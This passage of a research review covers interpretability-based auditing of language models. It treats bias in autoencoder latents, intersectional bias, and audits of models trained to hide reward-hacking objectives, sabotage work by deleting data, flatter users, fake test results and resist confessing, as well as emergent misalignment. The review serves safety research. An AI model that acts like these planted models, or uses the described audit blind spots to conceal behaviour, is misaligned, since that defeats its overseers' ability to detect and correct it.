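At the usual 5% significance level, about 2.5% of tests would show a significant reduction by chance alone, so only the first row is clearly above chance. The two multilingual collections had thousands of latents active at once, and removing one latent out of 10,000 is unlikely to change much.

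Ablation also increased bias in many cases. For stereotypes about disability, the average change was +0.28 with the English autoencoders for Llama and −0.09 with those for Gemma. A latent can push the model towards the stereotypical answer or away from it, and its description doesn't show which. An auditor who found a latent labelled "chronic illness" would have to ablate it to learn whether it increased or reduced bias.

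No latent had a similar effect on all the categories of stereotype. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had selected each latent for one category. It may help someone who wants to correct one stereotype without disturbing others, but an auditor can't expect a single "prejudice" latent near the top of a hierarchy to cover every category.

The choice of layer also matters. Probes distinguished stereotypical from correct answers best in the middle layers, but the estimated influence on the output peaked in the final layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. An auditor who chose the layer with the best probe would therefore be examining an earlier stage than the one that most directly determines the answer.

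Ahsan and Wallace had similar trouble when they tried to remove bias from Gemma. In a simple task where the 2B model invented patients with cocaine abuse, ablating the "Black" latent reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. But on the matched hospital notes, ablating all the latents they had identified as racial barely changed the answers. The gap for uterine fibroids narrowed by 0.05, from 0.51, and three of the five gaps didn't change. Most of the racial difference must have passed through latents they hadn't identified as racial, or through the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

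### People in two categories at once

In a concept lattice, Black women are the meet of "Black" and "woman", and inherit whatever holds of either. A model may still treat them in a way that neither parent would suggest. Suppose, as another invented example, that equal numbers of people from four groups apply for a loan:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 50% | 30% | 40% |
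| White applicants approved | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An audit by race alone or by sex alone finds no difference, even though Black women and White men are much less likely to get a loan than Black men and White women.

The idea that forms of discrimination combine in this way is called intersectionality, a term that *BiasConnect* (2025) credits to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. On an additive view, the disadvantages of each category add up, while on an interactive view the combination produces effects of its own, as in the table. *HInter* (2025), which tests language models for such effects, points out that results for single attributes can hide them and that they take a lot of work to find because there are so many combinations. With six kinds of category and five groups in each, there are 30 groups to check, but 375 pairs and 2,500 triples.

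Small numbers are also a problem for an extracted hierarchy. If 1% of texts mention one group and 2% mention another, and the two are unrelated, only one text in 5,000 mentions both. A dictionary of limited size is unlikely to have a latent for such a rare combination. The auditor could look at texts where both groups' latents are active, but a tendency like the 12% for crime would be based on very few examples.

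*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, August 2026) shows how hard it can be to predict a model's behaviour towards a combined group from its behaviour towards each group separately. The researchers asked eight models to predict how groups such as Black Americans, Republicans and Black Republicans would answer questions from 15 rounds of a US opinion survey, then used the real answers to calculate each model's error for each group. If a model took both categories into account, its error for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of its errors for Black people and for Republicans. In 75% to 82% of cases, the error for the combined group was closer to one of the two separate errors than to their sum.

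This comparison favours the single errors, because the researchers use whichever one fits better. They therefore repeated it on artificial data. A single error was the better fit 40% of the time when the true error was the sum, and 84% of the time when it was one error plus noise. The result for GPT-4o-mini was 78%, which is much closer to 84%.

A model's errors for different groups also have a lot in common, so adding two of them counts the common part twice. Another test avoids this by measuring how far each group's answers are from the whole population's. For real people, the sum of two categories described the combination better than either category did in 44% of cases, close to the 49% that perfect addition would achieve with samples of that size. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 9%, compared with a possible 30%.

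One could predict the opinions of real Black Republicans fairly well by adding up what is distinctive about Black people and about Republicans. The models mostly kept one category and neglected the other, and which one they kept was close to random. They kept the category that matters more to real people's answers in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% by chance. They were especially likely to drop race and religion, and instructions to combine both identities didn't help.

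The study suggests that auditors may not be able to infer a model's errors about a combined category from its errors about the parent categories. An auditor might measure a model's errors about Black people and about Republicans perfectly and still not know which of them would apply to a Black Republican. The study concerns predicted opinions, so it doesn't show that models would make unfair decisions about people who belong to two categories, and it doesn't examine activations.

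Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, tested GPT-4o and the Japanese model Swallow with questions about people who have several social attributes. For the same combination of attributes, the bias in the answers varied with the context. A map with one fixed link for each combination could not represent this variation.

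### Who chooses the categories

Every study here began with a list of groups, often chosen for practical reasons. Tumurchuluun and colleagues took their six categories from an existing set of test questions, which leaves out race, religion and nationality. Ahsan and Wallace compared only Black and white patients because they had too few notes about others. Mahran and Simbeck chose their 11 concepts themselves and acknowledge that different concepts would have produced different relations.

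A developer choosing which groups an audit covers has an interest in a short list, or in one made up of groups its model already treats well. A regulator could require the list to include at least the characteristics that the law protects, but these vary between countries, and a list written for the United States might omit caste. People who are likely to be harmed by a model's mistakes may know of categories that neither the developer nor the regulator has considered. It would be sensible for the regulator to set a minimum list, for affected groups to be able to add to it, and for the auditor to publish the final version. WordNet's categories under "person" are not a suitable substitute because they include slurs.

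An auditor who relies on probes or matched texts will not test a group that is missing from the list. Less obviously, a category that is too broad can hide a harmful generalisation about a smaller group within it. Suppose a model links one small denomination to fraud in 30% of matched texts, and the rest of the religion in 3%. If the denomination accounts for a tenth of the texts, the average for the religion is 5.7%, which might not attract attention. A list can also include the right groups but omit the signs a model uses to recognise them, such as the names in the mortgage applications.

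Methods that don't need a list can fill some of these gaps. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, developed one for image classifiers. It breaks each class's activations into about ten concept directions. For each picture the model got wrong, it then calculates a small change to the activations that would push the model towards the right answer. If these changes regularly add a concept to pictures the model wrongly excluded from the class, and remove it from pictures the model wrongly included, the model has probably been using that concept as a shortcut.

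On bird pictures, the method correctly identified the background, which the classifier used to tell waterbirds from landbirds. On photographs of celebrities, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the known shortcut was gender. The concepts the method found matched gender only loosely, with no correlation above 0.4, but suppressing them still raised accuracy for the worst-affected group by up to 10.4 percentage points. The method may have found only part of the gender shortcut, or it may have found other shortcuts that nobody had labelled. Someone would have to look at the pictures that activate each concept to tell which.

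The method requires knowing which of the model's answers are wrong. This is easy for hair colour but much harder for loans or job applications. If the answers treated as correct come from discriminatory past decisions, a model that repeats the discrimination will be counted as correct, leaving no mistakes to examine.

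## Have audits of internal concepts found problems that were known to be there?

Researchers measure an audit's error rates by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. To count false alarms, they also need to include models with no planted fault.

### The search for a hidden objective

In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. Four human teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. With so few teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

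The number of winning teams also doesn't show how much sparse autoencoders contributed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind are otherwise sceptical of autoencoders, but they cite the exercise as an example of how autoencoders could be useful for exploring behaviour that nobody can yet explain.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played it many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning, but an outside auditor may have access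 to neither. The rates may be too high, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents.

Both versions of the exercise used one faulty model, so neither could measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions as controls. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours.

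Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five models correctly, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But two sound models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both.

By itself, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on about 2,100 individual test conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence got lost in the overall report. The task was also fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The audit looked only at behaviour, so it does not show whether examining internal concepts helps.

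### Internal tools against plain questioning

AuditBench compares the two approaches directly. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one additional tool. At the end it made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. Some of the results were:

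| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model has to begin its answer with given words | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They worked well when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them, but without those prompts they did no better than chat alone.

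Tools that read or change activations helped with some models and not with others. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had milder training against confessing. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

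Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model except one, a group that criticised AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. On one version, the agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which had shown it latents for AI governance and regulation. Three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

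In another case, the hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The autoencoder showed the right clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent failed to use it and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor may therefore need help turning a list of concepts into a specific suspicion.

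The way the agent received the latents may also have limited their value. The tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts, filtered out incoherent latents, and listed the most active of the rest. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances might not affect which latents are active on such prompts. For example, one set of models gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the internal tools helped to find this.

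AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent is not penalised if nine of its ten predictions are wrong. A real auditor would soon lose credibility if nine of the ten faults they reported to a developer did not exist.

Other comparisons have found more benefit from internal tools, although much depends on what the auditor can do without them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that information from interpretability tools significantly increased an auditor's success at identifying a secret. The same kind of information from the original model, which had never learned the secret, didn't help, so the tools must have detected something specific to the secret-keeping model. But the auditor in the baseline condition saw only a prompt and its response, whereas the agents in AuditBench could ask follow-up questions.

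*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On two of three tasks, the trained model matched or beat the best methods that had no access to the other model's internals. One test used 20 models that each hinted at a secret word without stating it. But Anthropic reported in 2026 that agents with tools for reading activations were no better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour than agents that only read the transcript.

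### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

When the auditor already knows which concept to look for, a linear probe is the obvious alternative to an autoencoder. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a study comparing the two methods on prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They trained the probes on some kinds of prompt and tested them on others, including attempts to trick the model with new forms of role play. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to capitalize a dangerous instruction.

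The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

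The latents lacked some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the activations themselves. The rest of the gap is harder to explain. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly. After these and similar results from other groups, the DeepMind team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

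Autoencoders did help check the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training the final probes, so the linear probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the autoencoder. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results with simpler methods when looking for such accidental patterns.

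Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the negative results come from testing autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. In those tests, the researcher names a concept in advance, such as "basketball player", and checks whether a text contains it. Probes and prompts are good at this. They argue that autoencoders have an advantage in listing concepts nobody has thought of. Their examples include finding which features of news headlines predict clicks and which concepts a model represents when it adds two numbers.

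This distinction is fair, and it corresponds to the difference between decoding a hierarchy and discovering one. But AuditBench tests discovery, since the agent doesn't know the hidden behaviour, and autoencoders added little there too. Peng and colleagues' reply therefore explains why autoencoders perform worse than probes, but it doesn't show that autoencoders help an auditor find faults.

A hierarchy might make the latents easier to use. An agent that saw the latent for programming formats grouped with others for tests and expected results might have guessed the fault, and it could have started with a few general concepts instead of a long list. But the links between concepts could also create false leads. None of the tools in AuditBench arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so its results don't show whether one would help. Its models are public, so researchers could test this by running the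 same agent with a flat list of latents and with a hierarchy of the same latents. They would need to add models without faults to see whether the hierarchy produced more false alarms.

### Checking image generators for a named concept

Auditors of image generators often know what to look for, such as a celebrity's face or a copyrighted character. Websites like Civitai host tens of thousands of models that users have adapted to draw particular subjects, and the models' labels are often incomplete or misleading. Auditors usually check a model by trying many prompts and looking at what it draws, but the phrase that triggers the subject can be hard to guess.

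Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, developed a method that generates no images. These models learn to remove noise from pictures. Training adds random noise ε to a picture, gives the model the noisy version z and a prompt p, and minimises the error in its estimate of the noise:

‖estimate(z, p) − ε‖²

The method compares how the adapted and original models behave on material related to the concept. If they differ in the expected way, the adapted model has probably learned the concept. The comparison uses the late steps of noise removal, where the prompt has less influence, so the auditor doesn't need the exact trigger phrase.

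Yuan and colleagues tested this method on 320 models they trained themselves, each on one of 50 celebrities or 10 cartoon characters, and on 690 models from Civitai. The method was more than 90% accurate on both sets and 18 to 40 times as fast as existing methods.

Whether 90% is good enough depends on how rare the concept is. Suppose the method detects 90% of the models that have learned a certain character and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 100 out of 10,000 models have learned the character, the method would flag 90 of them, along with 990 that have not. Only one flag in 12 would be correct, so someone would still have to look at the pictures to tell which ones were.

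The method works without a taxonomy. The auditor defines a concept, specific or general, by a small set of example pictures. This is straightforward for a single celebrity, but the examples for a broad category such as "living politicians" might not include the one politician that the model has learned to draw. A hierarchy could suggest which members to check, but the auditor would have to supply it.

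### When a narrow fault spreads

The audits so far looked for faults that researchers had planted. In emergent misalignment, a model acquires faults that its training data never contained. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained a chatbot to write insecure code. The model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Later experiments produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of unsafe generalisation, and researchers have repeatedly looked for its cause in the activations.

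OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see which latents became more active after this kind of training. They found some that seemed to represent a "misaligned persona", and steering with them changed how badly the model behaved. This counts as a success for autoencoders, because the researchers didn't have to name the persona in advance. But unlike an auditor who receives only the finished model, they already knew that the model was misaligned and could compare it with the version before training.

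Zhang and colleagues asked in June 2026 whether one could predict the misbehaviour before the harmful training starts. They took the model's activations a for each test question and measured them along 150 directions d, using the squared projection

(a·d)²

A regression on these 150 numbers predicted how harmful the answer to each question would be after training, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The directions were random, so although the method gives some idea of where a model will misbehave, it doesn't identify a concept that is responsible.

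In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a simpler predictor, the distance in the original model's activations between each of 822 test prompts and the average of the harmful training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the worse the model behaved on it after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores within groups of prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best result. Still, the original models showed almost no such correlation, so the pattern must come from the harmful training.

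An auditor who knows what a developer trained a model on could use this distance to decide which prompts to test first. This requires only the original model and the training prompts, not a map of concepts.

### One general direction or a hierarchy?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that harmful training pushes a model along a single direction for bad behaviour, whatever the subject of the training data. Another is that the fault spreads through the model's categories, from bad advice about medicines to bad advice about health, and then perhaps to advice in general. An auditor would look in different places depending on which explanation they were testing.

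Earlier research supported a general direction for misaligned answers. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026) reported in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that such models also share some internal mechanisms. They studied three versions of a small Qwen model. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, the transformer components that move information between tokens, by how strongly each head pushed the activations towards misaligned answers.

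Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. If the rankings had been random, the expected number would have been about 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model, and measured the share of answers that were misaligned:

| | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports |
|---|---|---|---|
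| No heads replaced | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, especially in the versions trained on finance and sports. But the test used only nine prompts and one model with 3 billion parameters. All three sets of training data also consist of advice, so the shared heads could have more to do with giving advice than with harm in general.

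Li and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility. They compared directions from training data with different subjects and formats. One set expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos:

| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
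| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

Bad medical advice had more in common with a taste for bad music than with the same medical advice written as code. Ablating the direction for insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model behave worse. An auditor who found the direction in one model and used it to check or repair another could therefore do harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found no single "evilness" vector across its datasets, although it studied misalignment from harmless training data.

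*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side, arguing that different types of harm share one mechanism. It also uses a stricter definition of emergent misalignment, which excludes answers on the subject of the training data. This matters because a standard test question is how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice will probably answer it badly even if its bad behavior hasn't spread beyond finance.

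*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the spread follows categories. The researchers combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on harmful examples from one of the 12 combinations at a time, then tested it on all 12.

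In formal concept analysis, "medical advice" is the meet of "medicine" and "advice", just as "dog" is the meet of "canine" and "pet". The fault could have spread through either parent, but it spread mainly through the task, "advice". A model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject also tutored harmfully in others, but changing the task made a larger difference than changing the subject. Harmful training spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. An auditor using a taxonomy of subjects, such as WordNet's, would have checked other medical answers first and neglected financial advice.

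Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an artificial dataset in which they controlled how similar the subjects and tasks were. The fault spread further when either the subject or the task was more similar to the training data, but task similarity mattered more.

These findings may not be very stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and reports only limited evidence of stable signs of it in the activations. In its first experiments, a few harmless examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed differences in response length. Askin and colleagues also found that harmless examples from almost any combination of subject and task restored good behaviour. This would fit a general direction, but differences in length could have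 contributed there too.

The evidence so far suggests that the spread mostly follows similarity to the training data, and that the form of a request matters more than its subject. The spread is neither uniform nor confined to one branch of a taxonomy. The model's categories may still play a role, since members of a category are usually similar. To separate category from similarity, researchers could train a model on harmful advice about typical fish, keep the form of the questions the same, and compare its advice about seahorses with its advice about dolphins.
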